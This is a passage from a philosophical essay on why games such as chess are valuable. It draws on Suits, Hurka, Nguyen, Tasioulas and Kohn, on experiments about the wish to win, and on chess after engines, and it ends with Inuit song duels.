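A game also has constitutive rules, which forbid the most efficient ways of reaching the goal. A golfer may not carry the ball to the hole, and a chess player may not move twice in a row or remove the opponent's queen without capturing it. Within those limits, players are as efficient as they can be.

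Finally, players have what Suits calls the lusory attitude, which means they accept the rules because the rules make the activity possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine also uses an inefficient method, but he isn't playing a game, because he would rather have the machine. A chess player doesn't mind the rule against moving twice in a row, since without it he wouldn't be playing chess.

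In *The Rules of the Game*, an episode from the same book, Suits imagines two retired generals, Ivan and Abdul, who break every rule they can get away with. In their last chess match, Ivan gives check with an illegal queen move, and Abdul pockets the queen. Ivan rearranges the board so that Abdul is in checkmate, and Abdul throws everything except his own king on the floor. Ivan glues the king to the board, but Abdul has brought solvent. The match ends in a fistfight. Besides slowing the players down, the rules of chess are evidently needed for any position to count as a win.

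Some philosophers deny that chess fits Suits's definition of a game. Vossen (2008) argues in *Chess is Not a Game* that a particular game of chess has a prelusory goal but the idea of chess does not. Hickson (2022) argues in *Illusory checkmates* that before people had played chess, nobody could know that any checkmate position was achievable. Checkmate would then be something players discover, and chess would have more in common with mathematics than with darts. A defender of Suits can reply that anyone who knows how the pieces move can set up a checkmate without playing a game, as composers of chess puzzles do.

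Nguyen (2019), in *Games and the Art of Agency*, considers the definition incomplete, since some role-playing games seem to have no obstacles. Tasioulas considers it too broad. As Ridge reports his argument, the definition implies that a court is playing a game if it tries to prevent crime while accepting a rule against punishing the innocent, which is absurd. Hurka replies to such objections that a few counterexamples don't matter if the definition picks out something unified and interesting. His own argument requires only that the final position in chess is worthless and that the rules make it hard to reach.

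### Why difficulty might be good

Canada has given hockey players its highest honour and Britain has knighted cricketers. Hurka thinks people admire such players, and chess champions too, because they believe skill in games is good in itself, apart from any pleasure it gives. He argues that this skill is good because the goal and rules of a good game together make success difficult, and difficult activities are good as such. In rock, paper, scissors, the rule against waiting to see an opponent's hand makes winning harder, but the game is still not hard, so Hurka sees little intrinsic value in playing it.

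Hurka gives two reasons for thinking that difficulty is good. The first comes from the ordinary idea of achievement. Tying a shoelace is not an achievement for most people, and building a successful business is a greater achievement than making a single sale. The main difference seems to be how hard these things are. The second comes from Nozick's experience machine, whose users never bring about anything they aim at. Hurka thinks they lack two related goods, knowledge and achievement. In knowledge, a person's beliefs fit the world, and in achievement, a person makes the world fit their aims. The fit cannot be a matter of luck in either case.

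In Hurka's simple model of achievement, each goal that a person achieves is worth 1, plus 1 for every other goal he achieved as a means to it. Suppose that to give checkmate, White must break up the pawns in front of the black king and bring his queen across. To break up the pawns, he must sacrifice a bishop and exchange a defending knight. To bring the queen across, he must open a line and remove a rook that guards it. The four smallest goals are worth 1 each, the two in the middle are worth 3 each and the checkmate is worth 7, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected goals would be worth only 7. A goal that the player fails to reach adds nothing, so if Black escapes at the last moment, White still has 10 of the 17 points.

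Hurka would give extra value to achievements that combine varied tasks, hit precise targets or require someone to keep many things in mind at once, as a chess player does with the whole board. These features also make a task harder, because they require more skills and create more ways to go wrong. On this model, difficulty seems to be good mainly because it usually comes with complicated planning. Chess fits the model better than most sports do. Hurka concedes that sheer physical strength doesn't fit, and he leaves open why people admire weightlifters but not the winners of pie-eating contests.

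The model also separates the value of playing from the value of what playing produces. Hurka pointed out in the New Statesman (2019) that chess pieces arranged in a particular pattern have no intrinsic value, so apart from the fun, the only value in chess is that of meeting the challenge. He sees no reason to accept Aristotle's view that an activity aimed at a product gets its value from the product, which would make chess worthless. But he thinks that producing something good adds to an achievement's intrinsic value, so he ranks winning a chess tournament below an equally difficult campaign to free a country, and Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, below Nelson Mandela.

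Hurka finds a further good in the players' motives. Many philosophers have held that if something is good, loving it for what makes it good is also good. If another person's happiness is good, for example, so is being pleased by it. If difficulty is good, so is choosing a game because it is difficult. A professional who plays chess only for the prize money gets the good of difficulty but not the good of loving it, while an amateur who would turn down an easier version of the game gets both. Since playing for love combines two more basic goods, Hurka says it would not appear on a list of basic goods. The absence of games from a list like Frankena's is therefore weak evidence against their value.

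Gwen Bradford reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Achievement* (2015). As Ridge explains her theory, an achievement is a result that someone intended and competently brought about despite difficulty. Competence requires reason and overcoming difficulty requires will. Both are distinctively human capacities, and Bradford accepts the perfectionist view that exercising such capacities excellently is good for its own sake. She also thinks that reason and will form an organic whole when they work together in a single course of action, which makes the achievement worth more than the sum of its parts. A valuable goal makes an achievement better, but an achievement with a worthless goal still has some value.

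Ridge agrees with this argument that a difficult task requires will, but he thinks that whoever performs it exercises his will excellently only if he directs it at something worthwhile. A defender of Bradford might answer that a chess player who keeps concentrating through a lost position for four hours is using his will as well as anyone can, whether or not checkmate is a worthwhile goal.

### Pointless difficulty and easy games

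Tasioulas invented a case to show that difficulty is not enough to make an achievement valuable. As Ridge retells it, a man called Joe devotes his life to counting the blades of grass in as many lawns as he can each year. He counts by hand for twelve hours a day, fasts every other day and has to remember all the totals. He chose these rules for the sake of the activity they make possible. He finds it fulfilling but not very enjoyable, and he gets through ten times as many lawns as an amateur would. Joe appears to meet Hurka's conditions for a valuable achievement, but Tasioulas sees hardly anything of value in what he does.

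Hurka's model allows a partial answer. He says that we may deny significant value to an achievement whose subordinate goals are all of the same repetitive type, which describes Joe's counting of blades of grass but not a chess game with forty different problems. But this answer works only because Joe's task is repetitive. If he took up something as intricate as chess but as joyless as counting grass, Hurka would have to call it valuable, and Tasioulas could still say that it wasn't.

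Ridge tests Bradford's theory on the real case of a man who spent 66 years growing the longest fingernails on record. They reached a combined length of more than nine metres, left him unable to open his hand and gave him constant pain. If people are right to admire this, an achievement can be valuable even when nothing else about it is. Ridge doesn't admire it. He agrees that perseverance is a virtue, but thinks the virtue can be valuable without every display of it being valuable. That seems right about the fingernails, but it is less convincing when someone perseveres at something difficult and interesting, because then what they did seems admirable as well as the character they showed.

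Tasioulas argues in his abstract in *Games and the Good* that play, rather than achievement, is the primary good internal to games. On this view, achievement in a game is valuable only if something else about the activity is valuable, usually the fact that people are playing. Joe's case therefore changes if he counts grass for fun, in his spare time, for at most a week a year. If other people also join in, compete with him and hold an annual festival, his skill begins to look like a real achievement. The rivals may be part of what makes the hobby worthwhile, although the example also adds fun and company.

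Easy games support Tasioulas's view more directly. Pensioners playing bingo, children playing blind man's buff and factory workers kicking a ball around at lunch are not overcoming much difficulty, but few people would say they are wasting their time. Tasioulas even suspects that explaining the value of games by achievement brings the work ethic into the one part of life that was free of it. Hurka can reply that he is explaining only what is good about good games, which he defines as reasonably difficult. He also accepts that fun can make games worth playing. But if fun explains why bingo is worth playing, it presumably explains some of the value of chess too.

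Gingerich (2018), in *Freedom and the Value of Games*, calls theories like Hurka's "the difficulty view" and adds freedom as a source of value. Freedom would help to explain why an accountant might relax after a day of hard calculation by playing chess for several hours, since the chess may be just as difficult as the accounts but he doesn't have to play it.

Ridge thinks that neither play nor achievement is always the source of the other's value. He defines play as an unscripted activity done for the fun of it. A grandmaster who plays twenty memorised opening moves is playing chess, but he isn't yet playing in this sense. When two friends play a casual game, their fun may be what makes a good win worth anything. When someone beats a strong opponent with a beautiful combination, the beauty of the moves can give the achievement its value. His delight in the combination is then good partly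 because the combination is good. Other things can also give an achievement value, such as keeping the players' minds sharp.

Ridge also notices that players seldom say they play to achieve things. They mention the elegance of the rules, the fairness of a game in which, unlike politics, "bullshit loses", or the engaging challenge of chess. A player who loses has failed if he wanted an achievement, but if he wanted an engaging challenge, he may have had it in full. This gives Railton's adviser a reason to recommend a match he knows the player will lose. Ridge thinks people who play badly by any objective standard can have achievements in games too, which fits the pleasure beginners take in their first real checkmate.

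### Games as an art of agency

Nguyen agrees that games are valuable partly because people struggle in them, but doubts that difficulty is the point. He compares games to works of art, and says that a game designer works in agency as a painter works in paint. By agency he means roughly a person's capacity to act for reasons. The designer decides what the players will want, what they will be able to do and what will stand in their way. The well-known board game designer Reiner Knizia says that his most important resource is the scoring system, because it creates the players' motives. Someone who sits down to chess takes on an intense wish to checkmate the opponent's king, together with the power to move sixteen pieces in six different ways, and can drop that wish when the game is over.

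In what Nguyen calls striving play, people adopt a wish to win for the sake of the struggle, and he thinks they often do so for aesthetic reasons. Most tasks in ordinary life are either too hard or too boring. Careful calculation has a beauty of its own, and chess concentrates it. Anyone watching can admire an elegant move that escapes a trap and also puts pressure on the opponent, but only the player experiences finding it, when his mind is just barely equal to the problem. Nguyen calls this a harmony between the self and the challenge.

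This gives Nguyen an answer to Hurka, who had argued that the rules of games make things harder because difficulty is what games are for. The rules might instead do so because dealing with difficulty is a beautiful experience. If so, an easier game can be as good as a hard one or better, for example by giving players a feeling of power and ease.

Hurka (2021), in *How Much Are Games Like Art?*, replied that the beauty depends on the difficulty, since nobody finds elegance in a beginner's opening pawn move. He also doubted that a move in a game has as much beauty as a Beethoven sonata, and argued that if chess is still as good a way to spend time as music, something other than beauty must make up the difference. If what matters is harmony between a person's ability and his task, a novice who needs all his skill for an easy problem has as much of it as a champion with a hard one, and would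 have no reason to improve for the sake of that harmony.

Hurka's point about the novice is strong against anyone who thinks harmony is the only value in games, but he grants that Nguyen doesn't think so. One can hold both that the novice's evening was as rewarding as the champion's and that the champion's game was the greater achievement. Hurka also doubts that people playing at the limit of their ability have attention to spare for noticing any harmony, but this applies better to basketball than to chess. He admits that strategy games give players time to think about what they have just done, though he points out that nobody values a sonata mainly for the memory of it.

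Hurka's last argument returns to the experience machine. He thinks that having every aesthetic experience of a climb on the machine would be worth far less than climbing. Since the experience is the same, he concludes that most of the value lies in really meeting the challenge. The argument assumes that enjoying imagined beauty is not much worse than enjoying real beauty. Moore's ranking counts against this assumption because it puts deceived enjoyment last. Someone who agrees with Moore can explain what is wrong with the machine without giving up Nguyen's view.

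A person in an experience machine would only seem to climb a cliff, but he could really work out a checkmate in five moves. Unless the machine gave him a feeling of insight without the reasoning, his intellectual achievement would be real, though he would have no one to play against.

### What an opponent adds

Difficulty, fun and beauty could all make chess worth playing, but none of them obviously requires that somebody lose. Chess problems, such as finding a forced checkmate in three moves, can be very hard, and people solve them alone for pleasure and admire the best ones for their beauty. On Hurka's model, an opponent looks like a drawback. If two people each solve a problem with the structure described earlier, they get 17 points apiece, for a total of 34. If they instead play each other in an equally complicated game, and the loser reaches every goal except checkmate, the winner gets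 17 and the loser gets 10, for a total of 27. Having an opponent would need to make the game considerably richer to make up the difference.

Real opponents often pose better problems than puzzles do. A puzzle has an answer that somebody has already found, and it stays the same while the solver thinks, whereas an opponent notices what the other player is planning and changes his own plans to prevent it. The game also gets harder as the players improve, so two friends who learn together may never run out of difficulty. But that makes the opponent useful mainly as a source of good problems, and anything else that supplied them would be just as useful.

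Competitors can also feel pressure without facing a direct opponent. Hurka observes that a five-foot putt in practice is quite different from the same putt in a championship, and that many golfers want to find out whether they can handle the pressure. Solvers of chess problems face pressure too, in contests where everyone gets the same problems and a clock. They compete against rivals and are ranked, without being in conflict with anyone across the board.

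People can also surprise each other without being opponents. Nguyen describes a game called *Sign*, which is based on deaf children in Nicaragua who invented their own sign language in the 1970s. The players sit in silence, and each has to invent signs to convey a secret truth, such as a fear of turning out like their parents. Each player depends on what the others do and often misunderstands it, but nobody is trying to win at another's expense. Nguyen found the game intense and frustrating, and people describe chess the same way.

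None of these involves a person who is trying to beat you because you both agreed that he should. The philosopher Aurel Kolnai found this paradoxical. As *Games are not* (2017) quotes him, chess players must first "agree amicably as partners" so that each may try to defeat the other. Ivan and Abdul never reached that agreement, although each had an opponent who would do anything to win. In an ordinary game, each player wants the other to try his best to win, and both know it. A player who deliberately played badly to be kind would be breaking the agreement.

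This is the best candidate for something that chess has and a hard puzzle lacks. It supports the claim that opposition is a necessary part of another good, since two people can't give each other a real fight unless both of them fight, but it doesn't support the claim that opposition is good in itself. A sceptic could say that all the value lies in the agreement, which is a form of cooperation, and that the players could have got as much value from building a boat together. Whether they could depends on whether being opposed by someone you trust has any value beyond that of being helped by them.

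### Chess after engines

Computers have made it possible to compare human and simulated opponents in real life, not only in philosophers' examples. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion, in a six-game match. Today a free program on a phone can beat any human. People still play each other in clubs and online, and there is still a world championship for humans. Organisers treat secret help from an engine as cheating.

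This is what we would expect on Suits's definition. Marathon runners agree to cover the distance on foot, so the invention of the taxi did not make marathons any easier. Chess players also agree to reach their goal inefficiently, so they forbid using an engine, just as they forbid moving twice in a row, and the game keeps all the difficulty that Hurka values.

Computers may have made champions' games less valuable as discoveries. If Hickson is right that chess resembles mathematics, then the champions of the past were also discovering truths about the game that nobody else could have found. Hurka thinks an achievement is more valuable if it produces something valuable, and new knowledge is valuable. When a champion finds a brilliant move today, a phone could often have shown it to him in a minute. His games are as difficult as Kasparov's were, but they add less to what people know about chess.

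The survival of human chess shows that players as a group were not playing mainly to produce the best possible chess or to be the best player, human or machine. Players who check their games with an engine also come close to taking Brandt's idealisation test, because they see every day how much weaker human chess is than the engine's, and most of them still want to play. The machines' superiority does matter to some people. Lee Sedol, a champion at the board game Go who lost a match to the program AlphaGo in 2016, retired three years later and said that even becoming the best human player would leave him behind a machine he couldn't beat.

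Many players also prefer human opponents, although an engine can give them a game of any difficulty. This preference could be entirely due to reasons other than valuing the human struggle for its own sake. An engine on a weak setting may make mistakes that no person would make, which spoils the game. Human opponents also bring conversation, ratings, prizes and the chance to show off. Even if players do want a human opponent for his own sake, the preference is evidence about what they value, and its popularity doesn't prove that they are right to value it.

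A better test would keep the moves the same. Suppose a player wins a close and beautiful game online, then learns the next day that his opponent was a program imitating a human. He lost no rating points, the game was fair, and his ideas were his own. If he doesn't mind, he wanted good problems, but if he is disappointed, he wanted a person on the other side. His disappointment still wouldn't show whether he wanted to compete against that person or would have been just as happy working beside them on the same problem.

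## Winning, losing and the wish to beat an opponent

A chess player who insists on a human opponent may want company in working on a hard problem, or may want somebody to beat. Both players get that company in a close game, but only one can win. If beating someone has value beyond the struggle itself, the winner of every contest gets a good that the loser does not.

### The zero-sum and mutualist accounts of sport

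Argentina won the football World Cup under César Menotti in 1978 and under Carlos Bilardo in 1986. Bilardo's followers think winning is the only measure of success, while Menotti's think how a team plays matters most. Torres and Hager (2007), in *De-emphasizing Competition in Organized Youth Sport*, use the two coaches to introduce two accounts of what sport is for. On the zero-sum account, the point of a contest is to sort winners from losers, and opponents are at best means to each other's ends. On the mutualist account, the point is to find out how good the players are, and each needs the other to challenge him as hard as possible. The philosopher Robert Simon, who defended the mutualist account, called competition "a mutually acceptable quest for excellence through challenge". Since both sides can play excellently, the loser may still get much of what he wanted from the contest.

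The mutualist account of competition still requires keeping score. The National Alliance for Youth Sports, an American organisation, recommended that leagues keep no scores or standings for children under nine. Torres and Hager object that these children aren't competing on the mutualist account or its rival, because nobody finds out who won or who played better. Both accounts hold that players should try to win, but they differ over whether victory is what the players want or only a sign of what they want.

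*Competition as Cooperation* (Nguyen, 2016) argues against Simon that if victory is only a sign of excellence, a player should sometimes give up victory for excellence itself. Suppose a basketball player can score two points with either an easy shot or a difficult lay-up. The lay-up would show more athletic excellence and teach him more, but any competitor would take the easy shot. Simon could say that choosing the easy shot shows competitive excellence. Nguyen replies that people pursuing excellence together would set each other problems that were hard but within reach. Teammates do this in training, but an opponent in a match looks for problems you can't solve.

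Scott Kretchmar, another philosopher of sport, thinks Simon underrates how much athletes care about winning. They want to have won, and afterwards they value the victory as something they possess. He suspects that losers talk about cooperation to console themselves. He also thinks a victory next year can make up for a defeat this year only if winning matters.

### Striving play

Nguyen wants to account for the competitor's wish to win without making victory the point of the game. His striving players adopt that wish for the sake of the struggle, and they must value the struggle itself or the experience of it, not only what it brings them. Someone who plays poker only for money is playing a game in Suits's sense, but he isn't engaged in striving play. Neither is someone who values the game only when he has won.

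Nguyen calls winning a disposable end for striving players, because they stop caring about it when the game is over. People normally choose a means because they want the end, but striving players choose the end because of what they must do to reach it.

An opponent can help someone by getting in his way. Suppose Anna blocks Ben's shot in a basketball game. Ben has no use for a ball that has gone through a hoop, so he loses nothing useful outside the game, but he is now less likely to win. If he came for a struggle, Anna has given him some of what he wanted. If he came to win, she has thwarted a real aim of his, and they remain at odds however friendly they are.

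Anna has to choose a suitable game and opponent, but after that she can be as selfish as the rules allow. She doesn't need to have Ben's good in mind when she jumps, whereas on Simon's view she would have to keep intending to help him. Nguyen says he has more than once brought out a board game when an aggressive guest was ruining an evening at his house. The guest tried to destroy everyone else in the game, and they began to enjoy themselves.

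Nguyen and Zagal (2016), in *Good Violence, Bad Violence*, think that even blocking a shot needs a defence, because on a broad definition any attempt to frustrate another person's will is a kind of violence. They distinguish "significant violence", which attacks something a person needs for almost any purpose, such as his body, from "mere violence", which upsets only the plan he is carrying out. Taking a chess player's queen may ruin his plan to win, but it doesn't affect his marriage or his career. Many people would find "violence" too strong a word for this, but obstructing someone on purpose does usually call for a reason. In a game, the reason is that the player wanted to be obstructed.

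Nguyen answers Kretchmar's point about redemption by arguing that a disposable end can last longer than an afternoon. A man in an amateur football league can care about winning for several seasons, enjoy the whole story of defeat and recovery, and stop caring when he leaves the league. Nguyen grants that some athletes want to possess the victory and that their games are zero-sum, but he denies that they understand sport better than strivers do. He imagines that he and his wife are evenly matched at racquetball, and that a professional offers him free lessons. He turns them down because he would soon be too good for her and their games would no longer be close. If the purpose of racquetball is excellence, he has let the sport down, but he can't see that he has done anything wrong, and it is hard to disagree.

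On this account, beating someone has no lasting value, but trying to beat him does.

### When the obstruction does no good

Turning competition into cooperation in this way can fail for several reasons:

- *A player is unwilling.* A boxing match without consent is a beating.
- *The players are badly matched.* Most people get nothing from chess against somebody who crushes them every time.
- *The game doesn't suit a player.* In the board game *Diplomacy*, players make alliances and lie to one another's faces. Some people love this, and others are miserable when a friend does it to them.
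- *The game is a bad one.* Two people might agree, when drunk, to insult each other until one of them cries. Agreeing to it doesn't turn the insults into interesting obstacles.
- *A player cares only about victory.* The game is then good for him if he wins and bad for him if he loses.

The philosopher Steven Weimer argues that competition is acceptable mainly because the competitors consent to it. Two boxers, for example, have promised each other a fight, and they keep that promise by punching each other. Nguyen gives counterexamples in which people get consent and still behave badly. An expert martial artist looks for cocky beginners, gets them to agree to a fight and humiliates them. A husband who is angry with his wife suggests *Diplomacy* to their guests, expecting her to agree out of stubbornness and hate every minute. Nguyen accepts that consent is probably what matters if a boxer sues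 over a broken nose, but it doesn't settle whether her opponent gave her anything worth having.

Nguyen and Zagal therefore consider the systems that pair online players of similar strength part of the ethics of the game. They also think that a strong player who poses as a novice to find weak opponents wrongs those opponents.

A contest can also succeed for one player and fail for the other. The aggressive guest who plays only to win has a bad evening if he loses, while a striver at the same table has a good one whether he wins or loses. In the earlier sum for a contest, the striver's gain from victory and loss from defeat both disappear when the game ends, leaving the value of taking part. Most players are probably somewhere in between. The tennis player who sulks for a day after losing may well play for the struggle, but he is slow to let go of winning, his disposable end, after the match.

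### Do people only pretend that winning matters?

Some philosophers doubt that people care about winning even temporarily. Kendall Walton, in *It's Only a Game!*, describes fans who scream at a match and then go home as though nothing much had happened. He compares them to a theatre audience that weeps for Willy Loman, the failing salesman in Arthur Miller's play. The audience knows Loman doesn't exist but imagines that he does, and the feelings this produces are real. Walton thinks sports fans have a modest interest in the result and imagine that it matters far more. Joseph Moore, who shares this view, reports that his euphoria at a great ski race lasted fifteen seconds, until he began to think about the shuttle bus. These philosophers, known as fictionalists, say much the same of players, who may not notice that they are pretending. They make an exception for anyone who stands to gain money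 or fame.

Fictionalism explains why "it's only a game" is a sensible thing to tell a child in tears. Nguyen's account explains that too, because a striving player really does want to win, but only for a time. Unlike fictionalism, his account requires the player only to want to win, not to imagine that winning is important.

Morgan (2026), in *What Fictionalists Get Wrong About the Value of Winning*, rejects the assumption that victory is worthless. The fictionalist Nathaniel Baron-Schmitt describes basketball as getting an orange sphere through a hoop, and wonders why anyone would care about that. Getting a ball through a hoop is easy with a ladder, but winning means doing it more often than the other team, by the permitted means, while good players do their best to stop you. Morgan adopts Hurka and Bradford's view that difficult achievements are good in themselves, and concludes that victory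 in a sophisticated sport is one of them, though he doesn't claim this for noughts and crosses.

He also thinks the fans the fictionalists describe are unusual. He argues that most people who get excited during a match are still pleased or miserable about it long afterwards. Fans also detest match-fixing and faked injuries, which is puzzling if they are playing make-believe, since nobody complains that Sylvester Stallone wasn't really trying to knock out his opponent in a *Rocky* film. A fictionalist could reply that some kinds of make-believe require certain things to be real, and that this one requires honest effort.

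Morgan makes a good case that winning can be worth something, but it is less clear how much of that value comes from beating anybody. He allows that a loser who gives his opponent a good game has also achieved something, though less than the winner, because winning was the goal. If a player always pushes his opponents but never beats them, Morgan thinks the player's achievements shrink and may eventually count as failures. That seems harsh on a club player who loses every week to better players and improves every year.

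Even if Morgan is right about that player, the value he finds in victory isn't strictly zero-sum. In Hurka's model of achievement, checkmate adds to the winner's total but takes nothing off the loser's. Only one of them can have the extra achievement, but going without it is different from losing as much as the winner gains. The loser's disappointment is a separate harm, and it varies a great deal from person to person.

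### Paying to win nothing

Economists have tried to measure the wish to win by holding contests with no prize. Roman Sheremeta used one in 2010, and Price and Sheremeta (2015), in *Endowment Origin, Demographic Effects and Individual Preferences in Contests*, repeated it with 216 students at Purdue University. The students first played 30 rounds in groups of four for a prize of 120 "francs", worth two dollars. Each could bid from 0 to 120 francs. A student's chance of winning was equal to their share of the group's total bids, and all four students paid their bids whether they won or lost. The students then played one more contest for a prize of zero francs, knowing that they would still pay whatever they bid and would learn only whether they had won.

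A person who cares only about money should bid nothing for a prize worth nothing. Price and Sheremeta therefore used students' bids for a worthless prize to measure how much they valued winning. Students who bid more for that prize also bid more when the prize was worth money.

The rounds with a real prize support the same conclusion. When *n* people who care only about money and are neutral about risk compete for a prize *v*, economists predict that each will bid *v*(*n* − 1)/*n*². For four people and 120 francs that is 22.5 francs, which leaves each of them 7.5 francs better off on average. The students bid so much more than this that they lost money on average. In a review of 30 contest experiments, Sheremeta found that people bid more than predicted in 28 of them, by a median of 72%.

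The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much winning would have to be worth to explain this. If victory itself is worth *x* francs to each of four players, the predicted bid rises to 3(120 + *x*)/16. A bid 72% above 22.5 is 38.7, which requires *x* to be about 86 francs, or $1.44, so a fairly small pleasure in winning could account for a lot of wasted money.

The wish to win probably doesn't explain all of the overbidding. Students who had earned their stake by adding up numbers bid 11–16% less than students who got it as a gift, so some of the excess came from spending unearned money more freely. Bids also tended to fall over the 30 rounds, though they were still well above the prediction at the end. Students may have bid for the worthless prize out of habit after 30 rounds of bidding, or because they assumed the experimenter wanted them to.

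Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, compared different ways of awarding a prize. In one contest, a lottery gave the whole prize to one of two players, whose chances depended on how well they performed. In another, each player received a share of the prize equal to what their chance of winning the lottery would have been. Someone who cares only about money and is neutral about risk should make the same effort in both, but people tried harder in the lottery and earned less. Risk aversion is unlikely to be the reason, since more risk-averse participants made less effort. Those who valued winning more tried harder in every kind of contest, but this mattered less when the players shared the prize.

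These experiments are good evidence that some people want to win even without a prize, but weak evidence that winning is valuable. A student who wins a prize of zero francs has shown no skill and had no real struggle, since he only bought more chances than other people. Neither Nguyen nor Morgan would see much value in that victory, and the student might agree once he had worked out how much he spent on it.

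### What competing does to interest in a task

In 1981 Edward Deci and colleagues tested whether competing makes people lose interest in an activity. Each participant solved puzzles next to another person, who was secretly working for the experimenters. The experimenters told some participants to try to beat the other person, and the rest to do their best and work as fast as they could. All the participants finished ahead of the accomplice, so both groups could see that they had done well. The experimenters then measured interest by what participants did when they were free to continue with the puzzles or do something else. Those who had competed showed less interest, although they had won.

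Vansteenkiste and Deci (2003), in *Competitively Contingent Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, report that several researchers have replicated this effect, including Robert Vallerand and colleagues in 1986. But in 1996 Johnmarshall Reeve and Deci varied how much experimenters pressured people to win, and found that winners who had been under no pressure were more interested in the puzzles than people who had worked alone without feedback. Winners who had been under pressure were about as interested as those who had worked alone. Competing seems to lower interest, hearing that you did well seems to raise it, and the amount of pressure partly determines which effect is stronger.

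Losers were less interested than people who had worked alone, even without any pressure. Some kept working on the puzzles anyway, apparently to prove themselves, so time spent on a task isn't always a sign of enjoying it.

Vansteenkiste and Deci looked for ways to help the losers of a contest. They offered $3 to the winner of a puzzle contest and told some participants beforehand that solving three of the four puzzles would put them ahead of 70% of earlier participants. Losers who met this standard were more interested in the puzzles afterwards than losers who had no standard to meet. Those who were paid for meeting it later spent less time on the puzzles than those who were only told they had met it, though they reported enjoying them just as much. A mutualist would expect meeting the standard to help, since these losers learned something about how good they were, as well as who had won.

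There is much less evidence about contests in which some people get no reward. A 1999 meta-analysis by Deci and colleagues covered about 100 experiments on rewards, but Vansteenkiste and Deci could find only one in which people competed directly and some got nothing. The average loss of interest in that experiment was very large, but the results didn't separate winners from losers. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Kou Murayama and Andrew Elliot looked at how competition affects performance rather than interest, and found almost no overall effect. They argued that two opposite effects cancel out. Competition leads people to aim to do better than others, which improves their performance, but also to worry about doing worse, which harms it.

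These findings may not apply to friends who play tennis. The participants in Deci's experiment competed because a stranger told them to, which is more like school than a Saturday match. The experimenters also measured whether people wanted to go on doing puzzles alone. A tennis player who has no wish to hit a ball against a wall after his match may still be very keen to play his friend again.

### Kohn's case against competition

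Alfie Kohn, an American writer on education, made a much broader attack in *No Contest* (1986). He defined competition as an arrangement in which one person can reach their goal only if others fail to reach theirs. He argued that its defenders are wrong to call it part of human nature, the way to get the best work out of people, the most enjoyable way to play and good for the character. Someone who can succeed only if others fail has a reason to hope they fail, and Kohn thought this makes people anxious and suspicious and leads them to judge their own worth by whom they have beaten.

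One of his examples is musical chairs, in which children scramble for too few chairs and drop out one by one. Terry Orlick, a sports psychologist, changed the rules so that the chairs still disappear but no one is eliminated, and everyone has to fit on the chairs that are left. The game ends with all the children laughing in a heap on one chair.

Torres and Hager would reply that the harm comes from people's attitudes to competition rather than from competition itself. They borrow David Shields's word "decompetitor" for someone who treats sport as war and wants to humiliate his opponent. They would teach children that opponents help each other, because they think that if leagues merely postpone scoring, children will learn the warlike attitude later from coaches and parents. Kohn had already rejected this kind of defence. He blamed the structure of competition and thought good attitudes won't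 last long where one child's success depends on another's failure. Torres and Hager don't show that teaching would be enough, and they say that whether competition harms children is an empirical question.

The best answer to Kohn accepts that structure matters but disputes his description of it. Only one player can win, but both may still get what they wanted from the game. When two striving players are well matched, the goals they care about most are compatible, and each needs the other to try to win. Organisers can change how they pair players, how much pressure they apply and what losers learn about their own play, and still have a winner. The puzzle experiments suggest that at least the pressure and what losers learn make a difference.

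This answer doesn't justify every contest. When a teacher ranks badly matched children who never asked to be compared, Kohn's description fits well. He could also point out that losers lost interest even when nobody pressed them to win. And Orlick's game shows that children can have much of the fun of musical chairs without anyone losing. Tennis is harder to convert into a game without losers. If the friends stop trying to beat each other, they can still have a pleasant rally, but each of them is now hitting the ball where the other can reach it.

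### Would the wish to win survive reflection?

Whether a wish to win would survive an idealisation like Brandt's depends on what the person wants from winning, and he may not know. A thought experiment from Nguyen could help him find out. A scientist offers a badminton player a monthly memory wipe that removes whatever skill he gained that month. A player who prizes skill will refuse. One who loves the struggle should accept eagerly, because he can keep repeating the exciting early stage of learning. Both players then hear of a secret training method that guarantees a lifetime of easy wins. The player who prizes skill should take it, but the one who loves the struggle has good reason not to. We can add a third player who wants only victories. He takes the training at once, and he doesn't mind the memory wipes as long as he keeps winning.

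This last player's wish looks the most likely to fade. Brandt would have him picture his thousandth easy win as vividly as his first, and he may find that he no longer cares about it. If he wanted to win because he thought it would prove his worth, he may come to see how much winning depended on the draw or on an opponent's bad back. The losers who kept at their puzzles to prove themselves may also have thought that a puzzle could prove their worth, and they would probably persist less if they stopped believing it.

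But many people who want to win aren't making a mistake that information could correct. The striving player already knows that the result won't matter next week. If the fictionalists are right, people know that too, and it doesn't spoil the game, just as knowing that Willy Loman is invented doesn't spoil *Death of a Salesman*. If Morgan is right, beating a good opponent is a real achievement, and an informed person has a reason to want it. These three views disagree about why people care about winning, but on all of them the wish to win could survive full knowledge of the facts.

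Not every account of competition implies that the wish to win would survive idealisation for its own sake. Nguyen and Zagal say that caring about the goal of a game is instrumental to the experience of struggling for it. An idealised player who wants that struggle would still keep the wish to win, because it is part of the struggle and no better means could replace it.

That leaves Kretchmar's athletes, who want to have won and go on wanting it after the match. Brandt's procedure doesn't rule this out. An old man might know everything about a tennis final he won at thirty and still be glad he won it. His gladness probably depends on how good his opponent was, since few people treasure a victory over someone who could hardly play. If so, he had a reason at the time to hope that his opponent would be fit, well rested and playing his best, even though this made his own defeat more likely.

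## Song duels, dance battles and the comparison with art

Some contests, such as song duels and dance battles, produce a song or a dance that people can enjoy without caring who won. A tennis final, by contrast, is seldom something that people who don't follow tennis want to see again. Song duels and dance battles allow a direct comparison between competition and art because the contestants are competing and making art at the same time.

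### Song duels in Greenland

In traditional Greenlandic society, two Inuit who had quarrelled could duel in song. According to the website Greenlandic Popular Music, the opponents had to be of the same sex, and each performed songs meant to incriminate and ridicule the other. A performer usually drummed, danced and sang at the same time, and often acted too. The opponents could also slap each other's faces or wrestle.

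Many of the surviving duel songs come from Ammassalik, on Greenland's east coast. Plantin (2020), in *Attack, defense and counter-attack in the inuit duel songs of Ammassalik*, describes the duel as one stage of a quarrel, which began when one party challenged the other. The whole group could use the duel to arbitrate serious conflicts, according to *L'expression de la violence dans la société ammassalimiut (Côte orientale du Groenland)* (1984). In one drum song recorded on the film *Eskimo (East-Greenland, Angmagssalik Region)* (1976), the singer tells of a plot to murder him and challenges his enemy to a song contest to prevent it.

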